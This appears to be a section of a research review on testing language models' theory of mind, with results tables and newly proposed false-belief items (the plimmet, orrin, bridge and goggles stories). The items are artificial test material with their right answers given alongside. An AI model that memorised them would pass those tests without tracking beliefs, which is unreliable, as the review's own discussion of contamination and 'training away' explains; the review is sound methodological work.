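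This result answers the complaint about hand-picked examples, at least for transparent containers. It does not refute Kosinski's point about proof, since a model could track beliefs in some stories and still fail these. But in most of these stories, the models' answers did not change when the character could see the contents.

Kosinski's remaining objection is that a test can measure the wrong thing. He recalls an intelligence test that underprivileged children failed because one item required them to know what a regatta is. He argues that GPT-3.5 may similarly have failed the transparent versions because it did not understand transparency. This could explain the failures on two of Ullman's eight edits, but not those involving the trusted friend, the self-filled bag or the phone call, which include nothing transparent.

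GPT-4 passed the trusted-informant control that Kosinski later added to his own battery, but his version is easier than Ullman's in one respect, because the true information comes last. In Kosinski's version, a cousin phones after Sam has read the label, whereas in Ullman's, a friend speaks to Sam beforehand. Ullman had noticed that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to follow the label when the character read it at the end. A model that always followed the most recent source would therefore pass Kosinski's version and fail Ullman's. GPT-4 also passed Kosinski's open-container control, which tests for that rule better because Sam looks inside before reading the label.

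### Reasoning models on new stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. Ullman expected this and suggested principles for writing more edits, but he declined to provide a program that generates them because a model could train on the program's output and improve without learning to reason about beliefs.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested reasoning models, and Claude with its reasoning switched off, on newly written stories based on the same edits. In one story, a shoe box made of "see-through cardboard" holds children's toys, but its label reads "nike shoes".

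Each edit came with two questions. A model got full marks for a right answer with a correct explanation and half marks for coming close or for correcting itself when asked why. The table shows the average score for the two questions, with 1 as full marks.

| Edit | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a wrong label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
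| Character cannot read | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Trusted friend | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Character wrote the label | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Transparent containers, object moved | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Object on the containers, then moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reasoning models did far better than GPT-3.5 on the edits it had failed in the popcorn story. Reasoning also seems to have helped Claude, which got 10 of 14 marks with it and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and then writes a false label on it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys and got half marks. The reasoning models' written reasoning usually served as their explanation, so most of them didn't get this second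 chance. The benefit of reasoning could therefore be larger than the difference in scores. But each edit has only one story, which is too few to measure the benefit precisely.

No model passed the two edits that place an object in plain view. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, because he did not know about the move. De Haan and colleagues think these edits are hard because a reader has to picture the scene to notice that the flower is visible.

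The stories' wording is a simpler explanation for some of the failures. Neither story mentions Adu looking around, although Ullman's version with the cat on the containers does. Both end with Adu entering the room and the line that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A sensible person might think the question is about what he believed before he came in. Adding "He looks around and has a clear view of the chest and the suitcase" would rule out that reading, so a model that still answered "chest" would be making a real mistake.

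De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. Some figures they take from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues raise doubts about the gain in robustness. The figures are for a reworded version of the ToMi benchmark, with false-belief and true-belief questions scored separately.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
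|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning raised o3-mini's false-belief score by 37 points and lowered its true-belief score by 37 points, leaving the average unchanged. This looks more like a growing tendency to answer that characters are wrong than better tracking of what they know. The same tendency would produce the mistakes about Adu's flower. But de Haan and colleagues point out that o1 improved on true-belief questions with more effort, so the pattern does not hold for all reasoning models.

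A limited search in October 2026 found no results on these access edits for models released later in the year.

### Auxiliary demands and misleading hints

A model that understands beliefs can still fail an edited story. Hu and colleagues give the example of the transparent bag. To answer "popcorn", a model has to know that people can see through transparent plastic, apply this to Sam, and give what she sees more weight than the label. If it fails because it doesn't know what "transparent" means, the failure is not good evidence that it lacks theory of mind. The extra information could also make the whole story harder to process. Hu and colleagues expect this problem to grow because researchers will need more complicated stories to find failures in better models, and those stories add demands such as remembering more characters or reasoning about physical objects.

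Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered stories, though Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse than the people.

An edit can also mislead a model by mentioning details that don't matter. A reader expects each sentence to be there for a reason, whereas a child watching a puppet show decides what to look at. In Ullman's transparent-bag story, Sam can see the popcorn, so she doesn't need the label. But the story ends with "Sam reads the label", which suggests that the label matters. Hu and colleagues imagine a version that strengthens this suggestion by adding that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Both facts are obvious, so stating them may lead a reader to conclude that she has to rely on the label.

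They found a similar problem in an item by Shapira and colleagues. A hard drive contains only audio files, "yet, confusingly," it is clearly labeled as containing video files. An engineer's boss tells her that the drive contains audio and that she should ignore the label. The official answer is that she believes her boss. But the word "confusingly" suggests early on that someone will be confused, and a model might follow that hint instead. Shapira and colleagues suspected that training models to be cooperative leads them to pay too much attention to the false label.

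Researchers can test this explanation by varying the hint and the access separately. For the hard drive, this takes four versions, with these right answers:

| | Her boss tells her the truth | Nobody tells her |
|---|---|---|
| "Yet, confusingly, its label clearly states ..." | audio | video |
| "Its label states ..." | audio | video |

If the hint causes the failure, the model should get only the top left version wrong. If it answers "video" in all four versions, removing the hint has not helped, and the model is probably just repeating the label. A researcher could also give the character a reason to read the label that has nothing to do with the contents. If Sam reads the label on a transparent bag "to check the price", the sentence no longer suggests that she needs the label to find out what is inside.

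How much these objections matter depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer may want to count every failure if a product could cause emotional or physical harm. But a scientist who wants to know whether a model can reason about beliefs needs a test that isolates that ability.

### Adding one inference at a time

Pi and colleagues developed SCALPEL (Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae) to find out which demand causes a failure. They take a story that a model gets wrong, list the inferences a reader has to make to get it right, and state them explicitly in separate versions of the story. If stating an inference raises the score, the model was probably not making that inference by itself.

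They used 14 stories about transparent containers from Shapira and colleagues' set. In one of them, Anna finds a transparent container filled with ice cream. The label reads "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to complete "She loves eating" with either "ice cream" or "jam". The procedure had five steps:

1. Write out the steps that lead to the right answer. A transparent container lets people see its contents. Someone who reads its label also looks at the container. Someone who looks at it recognizes what is inside.
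2. Write a version that states one of these steps, and change as little else as possible.
3. Swap the contents and the label in some items, so that a model cannot succeed by associating a particular food with a particular container.
4. Collect 20 answers to each story in each version, with the model set to vary its answers. This gives 280 answers per version and shows how often the model makes a mistake, not just what its most likely answer is.
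5. Compare each version with the original. If a score rises, write further versions to test other explanations for the rise.

Pi and colleagues preregistered the first five new versions but not the last two, which they wrote after seeing the results and ran only on GPT-4.

| What the story adds or changes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: a transparent container | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 18.6% | 20.0% |
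| "that anyone can see inside of" | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| She looks at it and "recognizes what is inside" | 54.3% | 89.6% |
| She looks at it and "recognizes what it says" | not tested | 27.1% |
| She looks at it and "visualizes what is inside" | not tested | 55.7% |

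Explaining the word "transparent" by adding that anyone could see inside made no significant difference to either model's score, and GPT-4's score did not change at all. Pi and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the models understand the word, but it is evidence against Kosinski's suggestion that models fail because they don't understand transparency.

Stating that Anna looks at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score, but only to 40.4%, still worse than a coin toss. GPT-4 scored only 4 points lower when Anna read the label after looking rather than before, so the late-label effect that Ullman noticed explains little of the failure here.

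The big improvement came from the wording "recognizes what is inside", with which GPT-4 solved 11 of the 14 stories by roughly Kosinski's criterion. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had been failing to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognizes its contents. They also argue that the models are doing more than matching surface patterns. The improved stories resemble Kosinski's originals no more than the unimproved ones do, so a closer resemblance to the training data cannot explain why GPT-4 did better on them.

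### What "recognizes what is inside" gives away

The successful version nearly states the answer, which weakens this conclusion. Recognizing what is inside a container means knowing what it holds, and the story has already stated that the container is full of ice cream. GPT-4 only has to replace "what is inside" with "ice cream" and prefer this knowledge to the label. It no longer has to work out what Anna knows from what she can see, the part of the task that requires most of the mindreading.

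The two follow-up versions were meant to rule out other explanations for the improvement, such as the longer sentence putting more distance between the label and the question. Distance alone is not enough, because GPT-4 scored only 27.1% on the version with "recognizes what it says", which has an equally long sentence. However, that sentence also draws attention back to the label, and GPT-4 did worse on it than on the version in which Anna only looks at the container. The fall from 89.6% to 27.1% therefore reflects both the loss of a helpful statement about the contents and the addition of a reminder of the label.

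The version with "visualizes" is a closer match because it differs from the successful one by a single word. It tests whether any mention of Anna's mental state helps GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 34 points lower with "visualizes" than with "recognizes", so the particular verb matters. But people can visualize something imaginary, and can only recognize what is really there. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4 responds to a verb that implies knowledge, but not that one more inference about what Anna saw would have been enough for it to get the story right.

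A crude rule, that the model answers with whatever the added sentence points to, also explains much of the pattern. "What is inside" points to the ice cream and "what it says" points to the jam, so the rule predicts a high score for the first and a low score for the second. The rule cannot explain the whole pattern, because it predicts the same score for "visualizes" as for "recognizes", but it could account for part of the improvement. To measure its effect, a researcher could use an opaque container and add "Anna's brother, who packed the container, remembers what is inside". The rule predicts "ice cream", but Anna has only the label to go on, so the right answer is "jam".

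Kosinski's results suggest a more precise diagnosis than Pi and colleagues' own. In his open-container control, the character "opens the bag and looks inside" before reading the false label, but GPT-4 is not told that she recognizes what she sees. It still solved 18 of the 20 unexpected-contents tasks, and solving each one required correct answers to both the open-container version and its reverse. Pi and colleagues appear to have used the same June 2023 release of GPT-4, which scored only 36.1% when the character looked carefully at a transparent container and then read the label.

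GPT-4 could usually infer that someone who looks inside a container knows what it holds. It seems to have had trouble with an earlier step, inferring that someone who looks at a transparent container sees what is in it. The comparison is not exact, because Kosinski asked what the character would tell a friend and Pi and colleagues asked what she loves eating. The second question also requires the model to connect her delight with her taste in food, which is another auxiliary demand. A direct test would add two versions to Pi and colleagues' set, one with "she looks through the side of the container" and one with "she sees what is inside". If the first raised GPT-4's score to about 90%, the model would have been missing a fact about how people see through things. If only the second did, GPT-4 would still need the story to state that Anna sees the contents.

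Whether that missing step counts as mindreading is partly a matter of definition. Pi and colleagues regard it as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind and conclude that the models' abilities fall short of robust human ones. Hu and colleagues treat the physics of transparency as an auxiliary demand. Both descriptions fit, because the step combines a fact about plastic with a conclusion about what a particular person can see. Stating that "anyone" could see inside the container did not help GPT-4. GPT-4 may have had the general fact but failed to apply it to Anna, which would be a failure to infer what she knows.

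GPT-3.5 is harder to defend because it was right only 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance, even when the story stated that Anna recognized what was inside. Ignorance of transparency or a failure to infer what she had seen can't explain this, because the story supplied both pieces of information. Pi and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 also failed to make other inferences. The label seems to have kept much of its influence even though the story gave GPT-3.5 good reason to ignore it, as also happened in Ullman's story about the trusted friend.

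## Invented objects, words and worlds

Ullman's edits change one fact in a famous story and leave its bag, label and plot in place. Researchers can also replace these familiar parts, so that a model gets less help from its training data. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about arguments against attributing minds to language models, distinguishes minor variations on a false-belief test, such as renamed characters, from major ones, such as a substantially different scenario. If the training data contain the original test, a minor variation might reasonably count as contaminated too.

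Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and each degree excludes a different rival to mindreading.

| What is new | Rival that it excludes | Rival that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Names and props | The model memorised the item | The model guesses where such an object usually is |
| Objects and containers with no usual place | The model guesses from usual places | The model treats "left the room" as "does not know" |
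| Rules of perception | The model treats "left the room" as "does not know" | The model has learned a template of hiding, moving and searching |
| The pattern of the task | The model has learned that template | The model has learned a more general template |

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that tested language models' mindreading with invented words or altered rules of perception, although one may exist. The items below are proposals that nobody has yet run on a model.

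### From a stapler to a plimmet

The first item puts ordinary things in a new combination:

> Ilse and Rashid are in the kitchen. Ilse puts the stapler in the drawer. Ilse goes out to feed the goats. Rashid moves the stapler to the oven. Ilse comes back for the stapler. Ilse will look for the stapler in the

The right answer is "drawer". The control swaps the third and fourth sentences, so that Rashid moves the stapler before Ilse goes out, and the right answer becomes "oven". Both versions contain the same sentences, so no single word distinguishes them.

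A model is unlikely to have memorised an invented story, but it may recognise the type of story. De Haan and colleagues gave reasoning models three stories at each level of the Sally-and-Anne test, two of them modified. They warn that the models' good scores might still come from the structure all three stories share.

General knowledge can also produce "drawer", because staplers are more often in drawers than in ovens. Hu and colleagues make this point with the fork that Anne leaves in the kitchen. They distinguish such guesses from shortcuts in the test items themselves, because a model learns during training where forks belong and can use that knowledge on any test, however well it is worded.

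Swapping the containers exposes the guess. Let $S$ be the story's pull towards the start location and $P$ the pull of general knowledge towards the drawer. If the two pulls add up, the log odds of the start location are

$$S + P \ \text{(starts in the drawer)} \qquad S - P \ \text{(starts in the oven)}$$

With $S = 1$ and $P = 3$, the log odds are 4 and −2. The model passes the first version and fails the second, although the story influenced it equally in both. The average of the log odds equals $S$, but right-or-wrong scoring would show only that the model failed one version.

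$P$ should be much smaller for an object without a usual place, so the second item begins "A plimmet is a small tool. A florn and a tesk are two boxes." Ilse puts the plimmet in the florn, and Rashid moves it to the tesk while she feeds the goats. The right answer is "florn", and the same swap of sentences changes it to "tesk".

A model may assign the made-up word "florn" a higher probability than "tesk" merely because of its spelling, so the researcher should swap the two words in half of the items and compare their probabilities before the story begins. A model's tokenizer usually splits an unfamiliar word into several pieces, so the log odds must compare the probabilities of the whole words, each calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces.

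### Creatures that know only what they touch

In the plimmet story, Ilse misses the move because she is outside, so the absence rule still works. The third item changes how characters learn about the world:

> Orrins cannot see, hear or smell. They know only what they touch. Their arms can stretch from one room into the next. Moro and Tull are orrins. Moro puts a pebble in the jar. She stays in the room with one hand on the wall. Tull moves the pebble to the basket. Both orrins fall asleep. Moro wakes first and wants the pebble. She will reach for it in the

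Moro was in the room throughout, but she did not touch the pebble during the move, so the right answer is "jar". If her hand is on the pebble instead of the wall, she feels it go into the basket. The researcher can also send her into the next room, which makes four versions with these right answers:

| | One hand on the pebble | One hand on the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Moro stays in the room | basket | jar |
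| Moro goes into the next room | basket | jar |

The absence rule gives "basket" for the whole top row and "jar" for the whole bottom row, so it gets two of the four right. The always-start and reality rules also get two right.

A second control changes the law but not the events, by replacing the first two sentences with "Orrins see, hear and smell as people do". In the version where Moro stays with her hand on the wall, she now sees Tull move the pebble, so the right answer changes from "jar" to "basket". Any rule that ignores the opening gives the same answer under both laws, so it gets one wrong. A model that gets both right has used the stated law to work out what Moro learned.

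A model could still pass by picking the end location whenever the story contains "hand on the pebble". Further versions should vary the contact. For instance, Moro could rest her foot on the pebble, or hold a shell while Tull moves the pebble.

### Pang and colleagues' demand for a new pattern

Moro's story still has an object, two containers and a search. Pang and colleagues argue in a 2025 letter about Kosinski's study that new details of this kind are not enough. Language models learn from text written by people who have theory of mind, and often from human feedback. A model could therefore learn patterns that mimic reasoning about beliefs and fit new names or objects into them. To test this, Pang and colleagues ask for tasks with "radically different patterns" from those in the published literature.

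The fourth item is an attempt at one:

> Ada lives in the upper village and Pell lives in the lower village. The market is across the river. People who think that the bridge is open set out with a cart. People who think that it is closed set out with a boat. On Sunday everyone hears that the bridge is open. At night a flood closes it, and a messenger tells only the upper village. On Monday, one of the two sets out with a cart. That person is

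The answer is "Pell". In the control, the messenger tells only the lower village, and the answer is "Ada". Both answers reverse if the person sets out with a boat, so a model that always names whoever missed the news gets two of the four versions right. Nobody hides an object, comes back or searches. The reality and always-start rules give no answer, because the question asks for a person. The model has to work backwards from an action to a belief and then to the person who could hold it.

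Pang and colleagues do not say how different a pattern must be to count as radically different. The story about the bridge still contains an outdated fact and someone who missed the news. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) varies the task more systematically. It breaks the Sally-and-Anne test into attributes such as characters, objects, containers, entrances and exits, then varies one while holding the rest fixed to test whether a network generalises along it. Its networks take graphs as input instead of text, but the same procedure would work for written stories.

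Every false-belief test needs a fact and a character who is wrong about it, so some features have to stay. If a model has learned a template general enough to cover any fact and any way a character could fail to find out about it, the model must keep track of who knows what. By the standard applied to the repaired informed-character rule, that would be a simple form of mindreading.

### False beliefs as a sign of explicit training

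Performance on theory-of-mind tests jumped so suddenly that Pang and colleagues also suspect developers have trained or engineered newer models to pass them. They expect a model trained this way to infer false beliefs wherever a story resembles the usual tests. Their example is a story with a transparent container, which looks like a standard test but should not produce a false belief. If a model inferred one anyway, they would take that as a sign of explicit training.

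GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrongly inferred a false belief in most of the transparent-container stories that Pi and colleagues used. This mistake is good evidence that a model overuses a pattern, but weaker evidence that a developer taught it the pattern on purpose. The model could have learned the pattern from ordinary text, since OLMo 2 13B already favoured the old location after "thinks" before it had any instruction training.

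*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the effects of deliberate training. It reports on small models trained on theory-of-mind benchmarks by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. The models improved greatly on the kinds of question they had practised. But on OpenToM, which was left out of training, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. A model trained on ExploreToM fell from 27% to 14.5% on FANToM.

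These results support Pang and colleagues' advice, because a test in a new pattern would have revealed what a test in the practised pattern did not. Larger models might transfer more of what they learn.

The letter also proposes testing whether older models improve significantly through prompting alone. If they did, Pang and colleagues would credit patterns in the training data rather than anything special about the newer models. That inference is doubtful, because a better prompt could also bring out a belief-tracking ability that the older models had but seldom used.

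### The goggles experiment

Pang and colleagues took the idea of the transparent container from research on chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that avoids food in front of a watching rival may understand that the rival can see it, or may follow a learned rule about eyes and bodies. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in 1998 to separate these explanations, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it:

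1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that differ only in the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other.
2. Two people put the goggles on. From the outside, both pairs still look like mirrors.
3. The chimpanzee can beg for food from either person.

The chimpanzee has never watched anyone else use the goggles, so it has had no chance to learn how people behave in them. If it begs from the person who can see, it has presumably applied its own experience to someone else.

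Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) tried two versions of the idea in *The goggles experiment*. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned either that they could see through a mask or that it blocked their view, and then watched a person wearing a mask turn towards an object. They followed her head turn equally often in both conditions, about 60% of the time.

In the second version, the chimpanzees competed with an experimenter for food. The experimenter sat behind two boxes and pulled the food away if she saw the chimpanzee reach for it. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of dark fly screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen while the lids were open. Once the lids were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzees' side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. The 18 animals chose the opaque box in about 56% of trials, or 13 to 14 times out of 24, where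 chance would give 12. When the experimenter left the room, they showed no preference between an opaque and a transparent box.

The effect was small but statistically significant, and it did not grow over the trials, as it would have if the animals had been learning which lid was rewarded. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, used the same idea in a false-belief test. Some apes first learned that a barrier was see-through, and others that it was opaque. They then watched a video in which a man hid behind an identical-looking barrier while someone moved an object and took it away. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object. Their first looks showed no such difference, and only 30 of the 47 apes looked at the boxes long enough to count. *Dogs do not use their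 own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result for dogs.

Karg and colleagues and Kano and colleagues acknowledge that even an ape that clearly succeeds might have learned only that one barrier blocks the line between a pair of eyes and an object. It could then expect people to search where they last had a clear line to the object, without any idea of what seeing is like.

### What a written version can copy

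A written version for a language model could run as follows:

> You try on two pairs of goggles. In the red pair you see nothing. In the blue pair you see the whole room. From the outside, both pairs look like mirrors. Nadia puts a book in the box and puts on the red goggles. Tom silently moves the book to the basket. Nadia takes the goggles off and wants the book. She will look for it in the

The right answer is "box" for red goggles and "basket" for blue ones. A second set of stories swaps the colours. The design copies two useful features of the original: the cue is arbitrary, and the story never shows how other people behave in the goggles. Nadia also stays in the room, so the absence rule gives the wrong answer in the version with red goggles.

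A chimpanzee learns what the goggles do by looking through them, but a model reads it in a sentence. "In the red pair you see nothing" gives the model a general fact about red goggles, which it can apply to Nadia without referring to itself. For a text-only model, this is therefore a test of reasoning from a stated rule, much like the story about Moro. The model has also probably read thousands of stories about people in blindfolds, whereas the apes had never seen anyone use the barriers.

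The line-of-sight objection carries over too. In writing, it becomes the informed-character rule, which only stories with further moves or lies can expose.

### The same choice in two worlds

Muchovej and colleagues reason that if a model understands how beliefs and desires cause actions, it should apply the same understanding to two situations that look nothing alike. Their February 2026 paper argues that tests for children were never designed to check this kind of generalisation beyond the training data.

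In the first situation, ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He may like both fruits or only one. The model has to predict which container he will open.

In Muchovej and colleagues' task, Jason should choose the nearby box unless he expects it to hold only fruit he dislikes and the basket to hold something he likes. Only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires meet that condition, so a program that always answered "box" would be right about 85% of the time, and a high score means little by itself. The researchers therefore compared GPT-4o's answers with those of several programs, including that one. GPT-4o agreed most with the program that took beliefs, desires and distance into account.

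MovieWorld has the same logical structure. Jason is at a foreign film festival and can't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking, and genres replace fruit. Every combination in one world has an exact counterpart in the other, so a model that applied one abstract theory to both should give matching answers.

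| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| Jason's action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 |
| His desires | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations near 1. They also tested whether GPT-4o's inferences were consistent with its own predictions. If the model infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples and expects only apples in the box, it should also predict that someone with that belief and dislike will walk to the basket. GPT-4o was not fully consistent in either world. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

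The reality rule could explain the correlation of 0.78 for beliefs, even though that correlation looks like the best evidence for an abstract ability. The prompts for this question also stated what the containers really held, or what the films really were. A model that assumed Jason's beliefs were correct would give matching answers in both worlds without using his action.

The low correlation for actions is also ambiguous. An 85-minute wait may be a much bigger sacrifice than a 50-step walk, so a person with a good theory of mind could answer differently in the two worlds. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately avoided using people as the standard, so there is no human correlation to compare with GPT-4o's. They tested only this model, in November 2024, and the objects in both worlds are familiar. The comparison is new, and researchers could repeat it with invented objects such as plimmets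 and orrins.

### Choosing what a character does

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, argue that false-belief tests are now so well known that models may simply have learned to solve them. Their test changes the kind of answer a model gives instead of inventing a new world. The model plays a character in a simulation and chooses what to do after another character makes an ambiguous remark, such as asking "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. Five conditions vary what the two characters know.

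| Condition | Speaker knows about the handle | Listener knows | Listener knows what the speaker knows | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | Say that the window won't open |
| 2 | yes | no | no | Try to open it |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | Say that it won't open |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | Say that it won't open |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | Treat the remark as a real question about whether it can still open |

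Lombardi and Lenci ran 40 simulations in each condition, using remarks that included requests, suggestions, threats and irony. They used GPT-4o-mini, although their abstract refers to GPT-4. The model had to choose one of four actions, and its accuracy was low in every condition. Telling each character what the other knew did not help. Lombardi and Lenci think this supports the view that models rely on memorised patterns.

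In the first four conditions, a simpler rule predicts the right response to the window question. A character who knows about the handle tells the speaker, and one who doesn't tries the window. The simulation gives the model only the memories of the character it is playing, so following this rule takes no mindreading. GPT-4o-mini did badly in these conditions too, which suggests it had trouble with the format itself. Each character also had a randomly generated personality, which could change what it would be sensible for them to do.

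The fifth condition is the most interesting because the listener has to consider what the speaker knows, but its expected answer is also the most debatable. Someone who asks about a window with a broken handle may well want the listener to try anyway. It would be better to first ask people what they would do and keep only the remarks on which they agree.

### Separating unfamiliarity from a failure to mindread

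New material is also harder to follow, and Hu and colleagues list unfamiliar vocabulary among the auxiliary demands that can make a model fail for reasons other than a lack of mindreading. Stories that use ordinary words but random events can be hard to follow too. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduces StorySim, a program that generates stories about people walking between connected rooms. The researcher fixes a few key events, and the program fills in the rest at random. A typical question is "Where does Bob think Alice is?"

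GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on a classic Sally-and-Anne story with five events. On random stories of the same length, they scored 75% and 87%. Twelve students who tried StorySim's stories averaged 96%, so the stories are not especially hard for people. Familiarity with the classic story probably explains some of the models' drop, but the random stories also require tracking people instead of an object and have a different layout of rooms.

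A researcher can test whether a model's errors come from reasoning about beliefs by adding a non-social twin, a question with the same logic but no mental states. Getachew and Saparov did this with stories of 100 events. The belief question had the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" For the twin, they asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Most models did better on the twin. GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.4 differed by only 9% on the belief question.

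The twin lacks mental states, but it is also easier because it specifies which event to look for, while the belief question leaves the model to infer that the shared room matters. A closer twin would also leave the model to infer which event matters. For the story about Moro, it could use a logging device that records which container holds the pebble, but only while its wire touches the pebble. Tull moves the pebble while the wire is on the wall, and the model completes "The last entry in the log reads". The answer is "jar", for the same reason as in Moro's case. Like the photograph control, this requires an outdated record but no belief.

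Suppose a model's score on belief questions falls from 90% with familiar senses and words to 70% with invented ones, while its score on the twin falls from 90% to 72%. Because the twin's score also fell by 18 points, only 2 points of the 20-point drop on belief questions are specific to beliefs. If the twin's score had stayed at 90%, all 20 points would have been specific to beliefs.

Comprehension questions check whether the model has understood the story. For Moro's story, the researcher could ask whether an orrin can notice a distant fire, what Moro's hand was on, and where the pebble is now. The researcher should ask each question in a separate session so that it does not serve as a hint for the belief question. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* tested OLMo 2 13B on both factual and false-belief questions throughout its training.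 Accuracy on the factual questions improved earlier and was generally higher, but the model showed biases on those questions too, especially when it had to track people.

Answering "Does Moro know that the pebble moved?" already takes some mindreading, so using this question to discard stories would throw away the failures that the researcher wants to study. The question can still help locate an error, because a model can have the right information about who perceived what but get the belief wrong, as in *Perceptions to Beliefs*.

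### When new items become old

Invented words stay new only until someone publishes them. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for cases like their multiplication example, in which a developer updates a model on the items it failed without changing how it computes its answers. Putting the correct answers in the prompt can have the same effect without retraining.

The danger is greatest with closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's servers. Testing such a model exposes the items to the developer, who can also change the model without changing its name. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend openly available models. A downloaded copy stays the same, so a later rise in its score cannot come from new training. They stress that writing new items does not solve the problem, because the developer can train on those too.

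A program that generates endless stories partly protects against a model having seen the test stories in training. Getachew and Saparov argue that the chance of any particular StorySim story appearing in a model's training data is astronomically small. But their code is public, so a developer could train a model on its output. Ullman did not provide a generator because of this risk. Keeping some templates private until testing is over protects against it better than generating more stories from a public template.

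Researchers can also search the training data for the items, but most developers keep that data secret. Getachew and Saparov searched C4, a public collection of web text that developers often include in training, for exact five-word sequences from their stories, and found none. Their search did not cover other texts that GPT-4 and R1 may have learned from. *XToM* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, could only check for contamination indirectly, by testing the models themselves. Such checks can miss items that a model has seen but cannot reproduce.

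Researchers can search an open model's training data, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with parts of OLMo 2's. To find the template as well as exact copies, a search would have to cover stories, however worded, in which one person moves an object and another doesn't see the move. The number of such stories would also show how much exposure the model had to the template before testing.

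## Preregistration, scoring and statistical analysis

A researcher who combines matched controls, two verbs and several ways of learning about a move has dozens of scores for each model. Almost any account of what the model is doing will fit some of these scores, and the researcher can easily decide afterwards that those were the important ones. Preregistration guards against this by having the researcher publish a dated record of the predictions, materials and analyses before collecting the data, so readers can tell a prediction from an explanation that came later.

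### Registering an experiment that costs almost nothing

Psychologists took up preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on language models need it even more, because researchers can repeat a run in seconds for pennies and leave discarded runs out of the published paper. Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, with 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported that models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. False-belief tests are also sensitive to small choices. In Ullman's study, an accidental double space changed which answer GPT-3.5 preferred.

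Vaccaro defends preregistration against some economists' objection that it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro argues that rerunning the published prompt only repeats the published result, without showing how many other prompts the researcher tried. It is harder to stop researchers from trying everything first and then registering whatever worked. Vaccaro would require them to disclose their pilot tests in the registration, but this still depends on their honesty.

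Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter remedy. The researcher registers the experiment, with rules for which models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can tune the prompt to that model beforehand. They tested this on two tasks with a true effect of zero, using 11 combinations of prompt and settings and 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second.

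The second figure, 72.7%, is weak evidence that a prompt tuned to one model stops working on the next. In that task a model judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and Thomas and colleagues counted an effect if the model chose the later day at least 53 times in 100. A fair coin would land heads fewer than 53 times in 100 tosses about 69% of the time. Most of the false effects may therefore have been chance results that would rarely repeat on any new data, though the protocol still blocks them.

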